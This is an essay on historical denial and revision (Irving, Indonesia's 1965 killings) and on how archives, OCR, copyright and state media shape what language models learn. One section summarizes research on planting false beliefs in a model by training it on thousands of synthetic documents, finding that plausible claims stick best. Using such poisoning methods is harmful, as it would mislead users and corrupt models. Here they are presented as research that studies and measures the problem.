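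The case of Kristallnacht shows how the method works. On 9 and 10 November 1938, Nazis attacked Jews and their property across Germany. Irving wrote that Hitler was not responsible for starting the violence and intervened angrily to stop it. But Joseph Goebbels's diary, a telegram sent by Heinrich Müller of the Gestapo at 11:55 that night, and a message from another Nazi, Böhmcker, all suggest that Hitler knew of the attacks and approved. Irving gave a misleading account of the diary and left out the other two documents. He told the court that they added little, but Gray rejected this explanation.

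Irving's treatment of the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 is even more revealing, because he had doubted the key document before he used it. It was a copy of a German order of the day which suggested that the dead might eventually number 250,000. In 1963, before he had seen a copy, Irving called the order "spurious", and he knew Goebbels had exaggerated the losses for propaganda. A Dresden archivist warned him that it was a patent forgery. After he obtained a copy in 1964, he told his German publisher he had no doubt it was authentic, and he printed it without reservations in a 1966 edition of his book. The genuine order gave a figure of 25,000.

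Irving then wrote to *The Times* about the new, lower figure, and Gray gave him credit for this unusual step. But Irving kept casting doubt on that figure, and in the 1990s he was still telling audiences that 100,000 or more had died, so the letter is weak evidence that he was willing to be corrected.

New evidence is not enough to distinguish revision from denial. Irving had found documents that other historians had missed, and Gray called his knowledge of the Second World War "unparalleled". Evans agreed that Irving had discovered many new documents, but he told the court, in testimony reported by the news agency JTA, "The problem for me is what you do with them when you interpret them".

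The defendants presented nineteen instances of distortion, and Gray found their criticisms "almost invariably well-founded". Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Trial Materials* quotes his conclusion that Irving had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence" to portray Hitler too favorably. Even if honest mistakes would have favored Hitler only about half the time, nineteen errors on his side do not prove intent, because the defense chose them to prove its case and had no reason to present errors that went the other way. A fairer count would need footnotes picked at random. The Dresden correspondence is better evidence of intent because it records what Irving knew at the time.

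Gray rejected some of the defense's arguments. He thought Evans's criticism of Irving's military history "too sweeping", accepted Irving's explanation for one disputed Dresden statistic, and found that Irving had not broken any agreement with a Moscow archive. Even a convicted denier's work can therefore contain reliable passages, so readers should apply the tests to particular claims rather than to an author's whole output.

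### Indonesia's new national history

Indonesia's culture minister, Fadli Zon, proposed a new history of the country in December 2024, and details emerged the following spring. Scholars had reason to be wary, because a generation of pupils had learned the army's version of 1965 from Nugroho Notosusanto's national history. According to the academic blog Indonesia at Melbourne, an early brief for the new work described the massacres of 1965 to 1967 simply as a "resolution" of the September 30th Movement.

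On 6 May 2025, Zon said the new history would not change the account of 1965. CNN Indonesia's *History rewrite won't change official narrative on 1965, PKI or Madiun Affair* (2025) reports him as saying that the Communist Party (PKI) had plainly wanted to seize power. "Where's the controversy? There's no controversy", he said, giving as his reason that "those people declared it by themselves". If he meant the Movement's radio announcement, that announcement came from a group that claimed to be protecting President Sukarno. Historians still disagree about what the PKI's leaders knew of the kidnappings.

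The ministry missed two publication dates in 2025 before it held a "soft launch" on 14 December. *Secrecy shrouds government’s history book launch* (Indra, 2025) reports that the work then had ten volumes and nearly 8,000 pages, and that historians and rights activists criticized the secrecy around it. The set later grew to eleven volumes, and the ministry released five of them online to the public on 31 August 2026. *Indonesia launches five volumes of new national history book series* (Antara News, 2026) lists their titles. The fifth is about the formation of the colonial state, so none of them reaches 1965. The ministry planned to release the other six in September, but there appear to be no reports of their release as of early December 2026. Outsiders therefore can't yet check how the new history covers the killings.

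The ministry says it stayed out of the writing. At the August launch, Zon called it a "facilitator" that had left "substance, ideology, and narrative" to the 123 authors, who came from 34 universities and 11 other institutions. *Kemenbud Pastikan Peluncuran 5 Jilid Buku Sejarah Nasional Bebas Intervensi* (Nugraha, 2026) reports a similar assurance two days later. These assurances are hard to reconcile with what Zon said in May 2025, because a minister who had left the narrative to the authors could only have predicted, not promised, what they would write about 1965.

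Zon also argues that two decades of research have made the old histories out of date, and on some subjects he is right. Setiawan (2025) gives examples in *(Re)writing history*, including cave paintings in Sulawesi that are at least 51,000 years old and the popular belief that the Dutch ruled the whole country for 350 years, which is false for many regions. Updating the histories on such points is ordinary revision. The ministry's wish to put Indonesians rather than colonizers at the center of the story is ordinary revision too. Historians began the same effort in the 1950s, and Reid argues in *Indonesian Historiography* that they succeeded so well that Indonesia's history is now dangerously cut off from the rest of the world's.

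The project's critics object mainly to what the draft left out. Setiawan reports that the draft paid little attention to twelve gross human rights violations that the previous president had acknowledged in 2023, and omitted the protests against Suharto and his fall from power. Former attorney general Marzuki Darusman called the project an attempt to "engineer the past", and historian Asvi Warman Adam called it propaganda. Zon answered that ten volumes could contain "only highlights".

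Any general history has to leave things out, so the pattern of omissions is more informative than any single one. Several of the draft's omissions suit President Prabowo Subianto, whom the army discharged over the kidnapping of democracy activists in 1997 and 1998. But the draft also omitted the Women's Congress of 1928 and the Bandung Conference of 1955, which do not obviously embarrass him. Haste or poor judgment may account for some of the gaps. Zon can't defend his claim that there "was never any proof" of the rapes of Chinese Indonesian women in the riots of May 1998 in the same way, because it is a claim about evidence, and a government fact-finding team documented dozens of cases that year.

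Agus Suwignyo, one of the new history's editors, asked critics to wait. In January 2026, the university reporter Jesi quoted his view that people could assess their concerns properly only after reading all the volumes and comparing them with earlier national histories. That is fair to the writers, whose work may turn out better than the minister promised. But the first volumes are not encouraging. *Inconsistencies mar Indonesia-centric history books* (Indra, 2026) reports that historians who read them found questionable claims and gaps in chronology.

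When the volume on 1965 appears, a reader will be able to repeat what Evans did by checking whether it mentions the autopsies, deals with the army records that Jess Melvin found in Aceh, and says who killed the PKI's members, citing something other than Notosusanto. If it blames the party's leaders but answers this evidence openly, it will be a disputable interpretation, but if it omits the evidence, it will be denial. The number of historians involved does not change this, because all 123 share a sponsor and an editorial plan and so are not independent witnesses.

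### Should a language model defer to historians?

Most people who ask a chatbot about 1965 will not check any footnotes, and it might seem safest for the model to repeat whatever historians agree on. Tucker does not discuss language models, but his account of consensus supplies the main premise of an argument for this policy:

1. If a large, varied and uncoerced group of historians agrees on an account, the account is probably true.
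2. A model can usually find out what such a group agrees on.
3. A model can rarely judge the evidence better than the group can.
4. So a model should present the agreed account as true, and should not replace it with its own reading of old documents.

Tucker defends the first premise by asking what could explain historians' agreement that the Holocaust happened. These historians include Jews and Gentiles, Germans and Britons, and people on the left and the right. Their biases differ, so a common bias is unlikely to explain their agreement, and shared knowledge is the better explanation. The deniers, by contrast, are Nazis or Nazi sympathizers, and their common politics is enough to explain why they agree.

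But historians with different politics can make the same mistake if they rely on the same incomplete collection of documents. The 1983 volume on Guatemala, for example, could have misled both a Marxist and a conservative. Tucker's first premise therefore needs the further condition that the historians have had access to the relevant evidence or have independent ways of finding out what is missing.

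This condition may fail for a long time where governments keep archives closed. The Indonesian autopsy reports went unpublished for 22 years, and Moscow did not release Stalin's Katyn decision for 52 years. Tucker himself notes that historians came to agree about Soviet history as evidence became available. A model that followed historians before such releases would have repeated their errors and omissions.

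Defenders of deferring to historians can reply that the policy's failures count against it only if another policy would have done better. If an agreed account has a probability of 0.8, all its rivals together share the remaining 0.2, so a model that adopts one of them will usually be wrong unless it has evidence that the historians lacked. The dissenters who turned out to be right are easy to pick out only in hindsight. This is a convincing reason not to switch to a rival account, but it does not justify certainty. A model could state the agreed account and add that the relevant files are still closed. It could also treat a question as open when historians do, as with what the PKI leaders knew about the kidnappings.

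The second premise is weakest where a state punishes dissent, as Indonesia did with bans and book burnings. A model that counted Indonesian books on 1965 would probably find a large majority for the official account. That majority could grow if schools adopt the new history. Suwignyo expects the new history to change the curriculum, and *Prabowo’s textbook overhaul plan fuels revisionism fears* (Indra, 2026) reports concern that the president's planned textbook revision will spread it.

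Tucker leaves out coerced opinions. A less drastic approach is to weigh them using Bayes' rule. Suppose that a historian under pressure would endorse the official account with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. A refusal to endorse has a ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5, so one refusal cancels about six endorsements. These figures are only illustrations, and the calculation assumes that each person decides separately. On this view, public criticism of the new history from inside Indonesia is some evidence against it.

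This reasoning can become circular. Anyone who assumes that only a coerced or incompetent historian could accept the official account, and excludes those who do, will always find a consensus against it. The army's defenders could do the same by dismissing foreign scholars as hostile. To avoid this, a model has to look for evidence of coercion that does not depend on who is right, such as bans, prosecutions and book burnings. This works well for Suharto's Indonesia. It is much harder where historians keep quiet to protect their careers, because their silence leaves no such evidence.

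As for the third premise, a model that reasons as well as a historian may still be at a disadvantage because it has not read unscanned files. But this limits its judgment of a whole subject more than its judgment of a single citation. Gray, who was not a historian either, gave weight to the standing of Evans and the other experts, and noted that even Irving's own expert witnesses had not disputed Evans's points. He then went through the documents himself because, he wrote, "I must arrive at my own assessment". The Nation's *History and the Holocaust* quotes his finding that no "objective, fair-minded historian" would have serious cause to doubt the evidence of the gas chambers.

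A model that has both a historian's sentence and the document cited for it can similarly check whether the document supports the sentence. If it does not, the model should tell the user, even when the sentence belongs to an account that most historians accept. But a bad citation removes only one piece of support for the account, and other documents may support it just as well.

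## What digitized archives keep, lose and make readable

A language model can check a historian's sentence against a document only if it has both as readable text. Most old newspaper articles never become available in that form. Someone had to print the article, a library had to keep the issue, and someone had to pay to scan it. Copyright may then keep the scan out of open collections, and optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the image of a page into machine-readable text, may garble it. Each of these steps favors some accounts of an event over others.

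### What newspapers printed and libraries kept

Censorship does the most lasting damage, because digitization cannot recover articles that were never printed. In October 1965 the Indonesian army closed almost every newspaper it did not control, so even a perfect scan of every surviving page from that autumn would contain the army's version of events many times and the Communist Party's hardly at all.

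In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) point out that Victorian newspapers also had strong commercial reasons to reflect the views of people with property. Few papers were aimed at working-class readers, although most Victorians were working class.

Most readers threw their newspapers away. *The European Newspaper Landscape for North American Research Institutions* contrasts books, which people kept, with newspapers, which publishers made for a passing read. A newspaper therefore usually survives because some institution kept a file of it. Poor or persecuted papers had worse chances, and a government's own newspaper seldom has either problem. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) reports that economic hardship and political persecution affected how well archives preserved the Black press.

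### Which newspapers libraries chose to scan

Libraries have scanned only a small part of what they kept. The Boston Public Library has tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has digitized about three million. The British Newspaper Archive, a commercial website built on the British Library's holdings, offers over 92 million pages, which is less than a fifth of the library's newspapers.

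To find out which British papers were missing from the archive, Beelen and colleagues compared its titles with *Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for advertisers, first published in 1846, that recorded each paper's price and declared politics. In 2021 the archive held roughly 1,600 digitized titles, dating from 1780 to 1920.

By one estimate, the archive had about 20 percent of the titles once printed, and the share falls almost continuously for papers published after about 1860. Liberal papers' share of the digitized collection was roughly ten percentage points higher than their share of the press as a whole. Conservative papers were over-represented by less, while papers that called themselves Neutral or Independent were under-represented, generally by around five points. Mitchell's directory itself has faults, since publishers could exaggerate their reach and it left out several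 suffragette papers.

Whether a collection counts as biased also depends on what it ought to look like. Beelen and colleagues tried three standards. The first asks for the same political mix as the directories, the second for equal shares of each political group, and the third for a compromise that gives small groups more weight than they had. The researchers then measured how far the collection was from each standard, using a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p lists the shares in the collection, q lists the shares that the standard asks for, and m is the average of the two, then:

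JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A collection that is 10 percent Liberal and 90 percent Conservative scores about 0.15 when compared with an equal split.

The choice of standard matters most for Radical papers, which include the labour and socialist press. Judged by the directories, the collection has no overall bias against them, because they were rare. By the other two standards, it seems to have too few. A collection that matched the Victorian press in exact proportion would also reproduce its neglect of working-class readers.

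These imbalances seem to come from how the material was selected, not from censorship. *UK Newspaper Data* quotes the principles behind an early British project that scanned 48 titles. The selection panel wanted papers from every region, coverage of the whole nineteenth century, and every issue the British Library held of each chosen title. It usually picked a significant city or regional paper. The project also scanned only the last timed edition of each day, so a story that editors dropped in the afternoon is missing, even if thousands of people read it that morning.

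Beelen and colleagues think curators looked for long-running, "serious" papers and so favored partisan ones by accident. The share of Neutral papers rises steeply after about the first third of the titles digitized. By then the priority had moved from academic research to local and family history. A program trained on an early batch would therefore reflect a more partisan picture of Victorian Britain than one trained on a later batch.

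Selective scanning also favors wire stories over reports that only one newspaper printed. If digitizers scan one paper in five at random, a report in a single paper has a 20 percent chance of being scanned. If twelve papers print the same dispatch, the chance that at least one copy is scanned is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 percent. Real selection is not random, so these figures only illustrate the effect. But an archive will probably include a rebel headquarters' claims if a news agency distributed them, and it may not include one local reporter's doubts about them.

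### Copyright and the missing years

Copyright in the United States typically lasts 95 years, according to infoDOCKET's *AI chatbots need more books to learn from* (2025). It quotes Microsoft lawyer Burton Davis, who called it prudent to start with public-domain text because it is "less controversial right now than content that's still under copyright". The Signpost (2025), a newspaper about Wikipedia, describes two groups that limited their training datasets to public-domain and freely licensed text. It adds that US judges have dismissed many claims against AI developers, but that some legal scholars think others could succeed.

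The newspaper dataset that the Boston Public Library released with Harvard in August 2026 follows the same cautious policy and stops at the end of 1930. Under a plain 95-year copyright rule, newspapers from 1954 would enter the public domain in 2050 and those from 1965 in 2061.

Many American newspapers from 1954 are already out of copyright. Until the later twentieth century, publishers had to print a copyright notice and renew their rights to keep their copyright. Dell, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *American Stories*, explain that local papers outside the most widely circulated ones rarely did either, and that nobody renewed the copyright in individual news articles. Most local papers published well into the century are therefore out of copyright, apart from some comics, advertisements and serialized fiction. Papers from 1965 are less likely to be, because Congress later made renewal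 automatic for works published from 1964 onwards.

A few open collections cover the two years. Newswire, a dataset of agency dispatches from American front pages, runs from 1878 to 1977 and covers both. Southern Newswires starts in 1960 and covers only the second. American Stories has much less from these years, because most of its nearly 20 million Library of Congress scans date from before 1925. Commercial archives also cover both years. The *New York Times* and *Time* keep searchable back issues, which a cautious developer would license.

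The free text from 1954 is therefore mostly local papers and the wire copy they printed. Publications that sent their own correspondents or ran dissenting columns are more likely to be under copyright. Copyright could exclude Sydney Gruson's report that American outrage over the arms shipment had "boomeranged" and the article in *The Nation* accusing Washington of instigating the coup. It would also exclude *Time*, one of the coup's warmest supporters, so the exclusions do not all favor the American government's account.

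Digitized archives lose more of the perspective of people in the countries concerned. Newswire and *Southern Newswires* consist of dispatches printed in American newspapers, so a developer who relied on them would see Indonesia in 1965 mainly through American wire copy. Dell and colleagues left out foreign-language newspapers because ordinary OCR software tends to read them badly.

### How 1.5 million pages became 16.3 billion tokens

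The Boston Public Library partnered with Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, a group at the law school library that prepares library collections for use in AI. The dataset covers 1,473,635 scans of newspapers published between 1795 and 1930, mostly in Massachusetts. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, describe how they turned the scans into text.

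A small image-recognition model first drew a box around each block of print or picture. The team had trained and tested it on 1,020 pages with 47,485 boxes that people had drawn or checked. The model cut the collection into 83,147,041 pieces, called crops, about 56 per page. The crops cover 89 percent of the average page, and most of the rest is margin.

The team cut up the pages because traditional OCR programs often failed to detect the columns on whole pages, and newer ones became unreliable on dense pages. The team then ran two programs on each crop. Tesseract, a long-established OCR program, produced 14.7 billion tokens. The other, dots.mocr, is a model that generates text from an image one token at a time, much as a chatbot does, and it produced 16.3 billion.

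Other programs sorted the crops into types such as articles, advertisements and illustrations. They also picked out names, predicted the subject and put the crops in reading order. In a test on 723 pages, the reading-order program put about 81 percent of the crops in exactly the right position.

The Boston Public Library gives an example from a Springfield newspaper of December 1910. An older program misread the name of a funeral's host as "Mrs. Clifford a eyo", which the new text gives as "Mrs. Clifford Prevost". Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate that the whole job would cost about $25,000 on rented computers. The most advanced commercial models would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000 for the transcription alone. Many more libraries could afford the lower price.

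Cutting up pages can separate a claim from its source. An article that continues in another column becomes two crops. If the first contains the words "rebel headquarters said" and the second contains the number of soldiers, a developer who shuffles the crops will leave the number without its source. Such articles are rare in the older papers. In a sample that Dell and colleagues labeled, only 3.8 percent of articles ran over more than one block of text and 0.2 percent over more than one page. But they add that these articles became more common later, when paper was cheaper and type larger, so the problem would probably be worse for papers from 1954.

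### One warning for 83 million pieces

The documentation of the Boston dataset includes one warning for the whole dataset: "Some content may include inaccurate information". The record for each page has more than forty fields, including the date, the city, the type of each crop and the names it mentions, but none marks an article as false, disputed or later corrected. The closest thing to a content label is a count of words from lists about race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship, and the team warns against using those counts alone to judge a text.

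The dataset has no field for the news agency that supplied an article, though the program that detects names may tag "United Press" as an organization. The dataset does keep the newspaper's identity, the date and an image of the page. A developer can preserve that much provenance by keeping those fields with the text.

A general warning is understandable, because no group of historians could judge 83 million crops. Labeling the stories that historians have already exposed would be much easier. Once someone identifies a false dispatch, a program like the one behind Newswire could find its reprints and label them all.

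It is unclear how the dataset affects models. When the Harvard group launched, it planned to study how such data affects models' behavior and recall, according to infoDOCKET's *A New Research Initiative From the Harvard Law School Library*, but Cargnelutti and colleagues report no such results.

### Which pages the software misreads

OCR errors affect some newspapers more than others. Dell and colleagues used a program to sort 438 million blocks of article text by legibility. It classed 335 million as legible, 77 million as borderline and 26 million as illegible, and they did not transcribe the illegible blocks. The illegible share varied by place and period, so the loss was not random. In a comparison with ten pages that students had typed out by hand, about 5 percent of characters in the final text were wrong, and about 9 percent in headlines.

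Beelen and colleagues came across a political pattern in OCR errors while listing the words that most distinguished each group of British papers. These errors made up 42.5 percent of the words on the Liberal list, 13 percent on the Neutral list and 1.5 percent on the Conservative list. If garbled words were equally common in every group, they would rarely appear on such lists. There was a similar difference by price, with errors making up 38 percent of the list for papers costing a penny or less and under 1 percent for more expensive ones.

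These percentages describe lists of distinctive words, so they do not mean that 42.5 percent of the Liberal text is garbled. But they are good evidence that a keyword search will miss more in Liberal and cheap papers. Beelen and colleagues suspect that poor-quality paper is the cause but have not confirmed it. Digitizers scanned too many Liberal papers for their share of the press, and the software garbled more of their text. Scanning more of them would not fix the garbling.

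Newer OCR models garble less text, but some of their mistakes are harder to notice. Cargnelutti and colleagues show a damaged advertisement for storage rooms in which Tesseract read "Rooms" as "Revs s", while an earlier version of their newer model filled in the missing letters correctly. They caution that the same guessing can introduce errors. The misspelled "Teguciagalpa" on the Anaheim page at least alerts readers to a mistake somewhere. If a model misread a smudged "5,000-man army" as a "500-man army", the sentence would look normal, and readers would have no sign that the original gave a larger, less accurate figure.

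Researchers can catch some of these mistakes in the Boston dataset by checking its two transcriptions against each other and the image. Errors in the Black press are more likely to go unnoticed because, as *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* points out, the tests for comparing OCR programs include too few Black newspapers.

### Why corrections are harder to find than the original stories

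The Anaheim page is online with searchable text, and anyone can find it by searching for "Guatemala" and "army". The corrections are harder to access. Piero Gleijeses's *Shattered Hope* and John Roosa's *Pretext for Mass Murder* will be under copyright for decades, so a developer who avoids copyrighted text will miss both.

American government records are an important exception, because works by federal officials have no copyright in the United States. The State Department's 2003 volume on Guatemala, which its editors carefully transcribed, is free to copy, but so is the 1983 volume that left out the CIA. The CIA's released files are legally open too, but many are scans of old typescripts with stamps, handwriting and blacked-out passages. OCR programs probably do worse on these than on a printed page, and a program that guesses at missing letters might invent a word where a reviewer had deleted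 one.

The Boston dataset's cut-off date adds to the imbalance. The dataset includes newspapers from the First World War, when governments on both sides ran large propaganda campaigns, but nothing that historians wrote about those campaigns after 1930. Some developers train models only on text from before that date, and such a model could learn a wartime story but not a correction published later.

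A collection can contain both a story and its correction without linking them. If a newspaper printed a correction a week later, it is a separate crop in the Boston dataset, with no field connecting it to the original story. Corrections are also outnumbered, because a successful wire story appeared about a dozen times on American front pages, while a historian may correct it in a single footnote.

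For famous events the imbalance is smaller than this suggests. Newspapers reported on the CIA's Guatemalan files in 1997 and 2003, and websites about the coup commonly describe the agency's role, so the correct outline probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on the modern web. The imbalance is greater for minor claims, such as those about the size of a rebel force or those in the US Information Agency's unsigned article on "Kremlin Coordination". For many of these, the original may be the only readable account. A researcher could measure the imbalance by taking a list of exposed stories and counting how many passages in an open collection repeat each one and how many correct it.

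### Old encyclopedias that anyone can copy

The same filters apply to reference works, but the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* is unusually accessible. It is out of copyright, and Wolfram's *1911 Encyclopedia Britannica* provides its complete text in machine-readable form.

Wikipedia considered using it almost from the start. *Wikipedia 10K Redux*, a collection of the site's earliest edits, includes a proposal to put in the entire text and let people update it. The writer was already pasting in the *CIA World Factbook*, the agency's public guide to the world's countries. Government publications are practical sources for a free encyclopedia because they cost nothing to copy.

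According to Wikipedia's WikiProject Encyclopaedia Britannica, volunteers began adapting much of the still-useful text from the 1911 edition in 2006, especially on subjects that had no article. Editors have since improved or replaced a lot of it. Some of the old text survives, but the project gives no figure for how much. Its tags identify articles that took text from the 1911 edition, but a tag can remain after most of that text is gone. Comparing the tagged articles with the original, sentence by sentence, would give a better estimate.

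A private publisher produced the 1911 edition, so its slant is ordinary bias, not state propaganda. Still, the project warns that articles on British subjects exaggerate achievements and play down anything that might damage a reputation. It also says that the original authors' biases in approaching history can survive modernization. For example, the project itself advises editors to replace "the first white man" with "the first European", which removes the dated wording but keeps the newcomer's point of view.

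Wikipedia has some safeguards for these old texts that the Boston newspapers lack. Editors can tag an article as possibly out of date, must credit borrowed text, and are not supposed to use the old edition to contradict well-sourced later work. None of this helps a developer who downloads the 1911 text directly, and a model trained on both versions will learn from the original article as well as the revised one.

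## How a language model absorbs an archive's account

When a model learns from both an old text, such as the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a later revision, the account it gives depends on how often each appeared in the training data, what text surrounded it, and how the user words the question.

### From repeated text to a likely answer

Suppose that a collection contains thirteen passages with the words "In June 1954 the rebel army numbered". Twelve are reprints of one wire story and continue with "5,000 men". The thirteenth comes from a historian and continues with "about 480". Let p be the probability that the model gives to the first ending, and 1 − p the probability that it gives to the second. Training tries to reduce the loss, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the endings that actually occurred:

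L(p) = −12 ln p − ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where 12/p = 1/(1 − p), which gives p = 12/13, or about 92 percent. A model that fitted these passages perfectly would produce the wire story's figure twelve times as often as the historian's. The loss counts every reprint as a new observation, but under Bayes' rule, a reprint that would have appeared whether or not the story was true is no evidence for the story.

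Real models use the surrounding text as well as the count of each ending. If the twelve reprints begin with a Honduran dateline and the historian's sentence follows a discussion of CIA files, the model can learn to give each figure in its own context. A user who asks in the language of a modern history book may then get 480, and one who pastes in the start of the dispatch may get 5,000. The model can only learn this difference if the collection contains a correction, and many minor claims have none.

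The source gets lost in the same process. Developers shuffle the documents, and each one changes the model's numbers slightly, but nothing records which document caused which change. A newspaper's name or date has a lasting effect only to the extent that it helped the model predict the words that followed. If somebody later asks about the revolt without mentioning a newspaper, the model can give the figure without indicating that it began as an exile's claim.

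### How much repetition it takes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how much text it takes to make a model treat a false claim as true. They had another model write thousands of news articles, textbook pages and similar documents that took the claim for granted. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from the plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf league in 2022) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

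The model usually began to favor a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. After 40,000, it used the plausible claims when it wrote code or made rough estimates, and mostly kept to them through four turns of counterarguments from a second model. It dropped the absurd claims much more easily. Training also worked better on claims to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability. This is a concern with planted stories, because their authors try to make them plausible.

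In the experiments, training many times on a few thousand documents worked about as well for the more plausible claims as training once on 40,000 different ones. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked about a claim directly, but a great deal when the model had to work out what followed from it. The Indonesian army's account of 1965 was repeated in varied forms, including broadcasts, newspapers, confessions and schoolbooks, so a model could absorb it more thoroughly than a wire story that was reprinted many times.

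The 2,000-document figure is not a threshold for archives, because Slocum and colleagues added their documents to a finished model, usually one claim at a time, and did not mix in documents that argued the other side. In pretraining, an old story makes up a far smaller share of the text and may appear alongside its correction. Still, a model's general knowledge clearly doesn't reliably lead it to reject a plausible falsehood.

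### Chinese state media in training data

The most thorough research on real propaganda in training data concerns present-day China. *State media control influences large language models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *Nature* in May 2026, reports six linked studies. The researchers began with 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers that earlier research had traced to Chinese government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine, and called the whole set "state-coordinated" media.

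In the first study, they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset of web pages, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. They found over 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the nearly 190 million documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. For documents about soccer or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

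Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked all those sites would still collect most of the state's text from other pages that had copied it.

The researchers also report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this ratio compares text copied anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. A fairer ratio is 12 to 1, which they found when they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way.

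CulturaX is open, but the companies behind commercial models do not publish their training data. For the second study, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other web pages. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models came close to the original wording for 3 to almost 10 percent of the state phrases, at least as often as for the ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that the phrases were in the training data. The test does not measure how much state media the models retained overall, because the researchers chose common phrases and models memorize repeated text more readily.

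The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a small open model whose training data included very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on three sets of documents. The first set contained scripted articles, the second other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same period, and the third ordinary Chinese web pages. The researchers then gave all the copies the same training in English on how to answer questions.

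After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer about China's government than the base model almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favorable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered no and described China as a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still described it as an autocratic state.

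This experiment provides most of the causal evidence because it is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed the training text and observed the result. The comparison with other news also helps separate the effect of the government's scripts from that of the subject matter. But the 80 percent figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer tone counts the same as a reversal. The researchers also trained the model on the scripted articles last, and later text tends to have more influence. They advise caution about the result for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

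### The same question in two languages

The trained model changed most when the researchers questioned it in Chinese. They reasoned that if commercial models had learned from the same material, those models should also give answers more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, with both translated into one language so that the assistants could not tell which had originally been in Chinese. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

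When another language model was the judge, the figure was 88.2 percent for Claude Opus and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, both higher than the figures for the same companies' smaller models. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English, and compared the results with an index of press freedom. Answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to the government where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

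The pattern disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so differences in politeness between languages do not explain the result well. It is harder to rule out that people everywhere write warmly about their own country, because such patriotic writing may be more common where the press is less free.

Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on all six together. The studies are not fully independent, because several use the same Chinese articles and four use a language model as judge. The researchers checked one set of these judgments against human ones and found little difference. They also point out that nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that never read state media. There is very strong evidence that state-controlled text is in the training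 data, and good but less direct evidence that it causes the differences between languages.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

By the time the paper appeared, companies had retired most of the models it tested. Co-author Messing built a website that repeats the main tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model still gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China, answers tended to be more pro-government where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89).

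Messing also reports that newer models memorize far more of the state phrases. Part of this increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the website, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and were told to continue the text without comment. The scoring program also now accepts a match anywhere in the answer. The researchers rescored the old answers the same way, but those answers were shorter and were written without the instruction. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model avoids this problem, and the state phrases still do at least as well.

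A small gap between languages does not show that a model is free of state influence. *Model Audit*, another page on the site, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was more favorable to China in Chinese than in English in only 59 percent of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favorable. It described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". The newer tests also leave out every question that a model refused to answer in either language. In the international comparison, *Cross-National Audit* puts refusals at 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5, so DeepSeek's results are weak evidence of how it would answer the questions it avoids.

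### From current media to 1954 and 1965

Waight and colleagues studied current media and did not trace any mid-century propaganda into a model's answers. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. American wire stories about Guatemala partly meet the first two conditions but not the third, because English is the most abundant language in training data. Most of the corrections are also in English.

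Indonesian is a better fit because Indonesia was one of the 37 countries and its schools taught the army's version of 1965 for decades. A question in Indonesian about the women at Lubang Buaya is therefore more likely to make a model repeat an old falsehood than a question in English about the size of Castillo Armas's army. This is only a prediction, but it would be easy to test.

The methods of the *Nature* study would also work for a single planted text, such as the US Information Agency's "Kremlin Coordination of Guatemalan Moves". A researcher could search open collections for its phrases, ask models to complete them, and train a small model with and without the newspapers that printed them. The last step matters most, because a model that describes Arbenz as a Soviet puppet could have learned this from American editorials that no official had arranged.

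### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have trained models only on old documents, partly so that historians can query a model that has no information about how events turned out. These models show what a language model learns from an archive without later writers' corrections.

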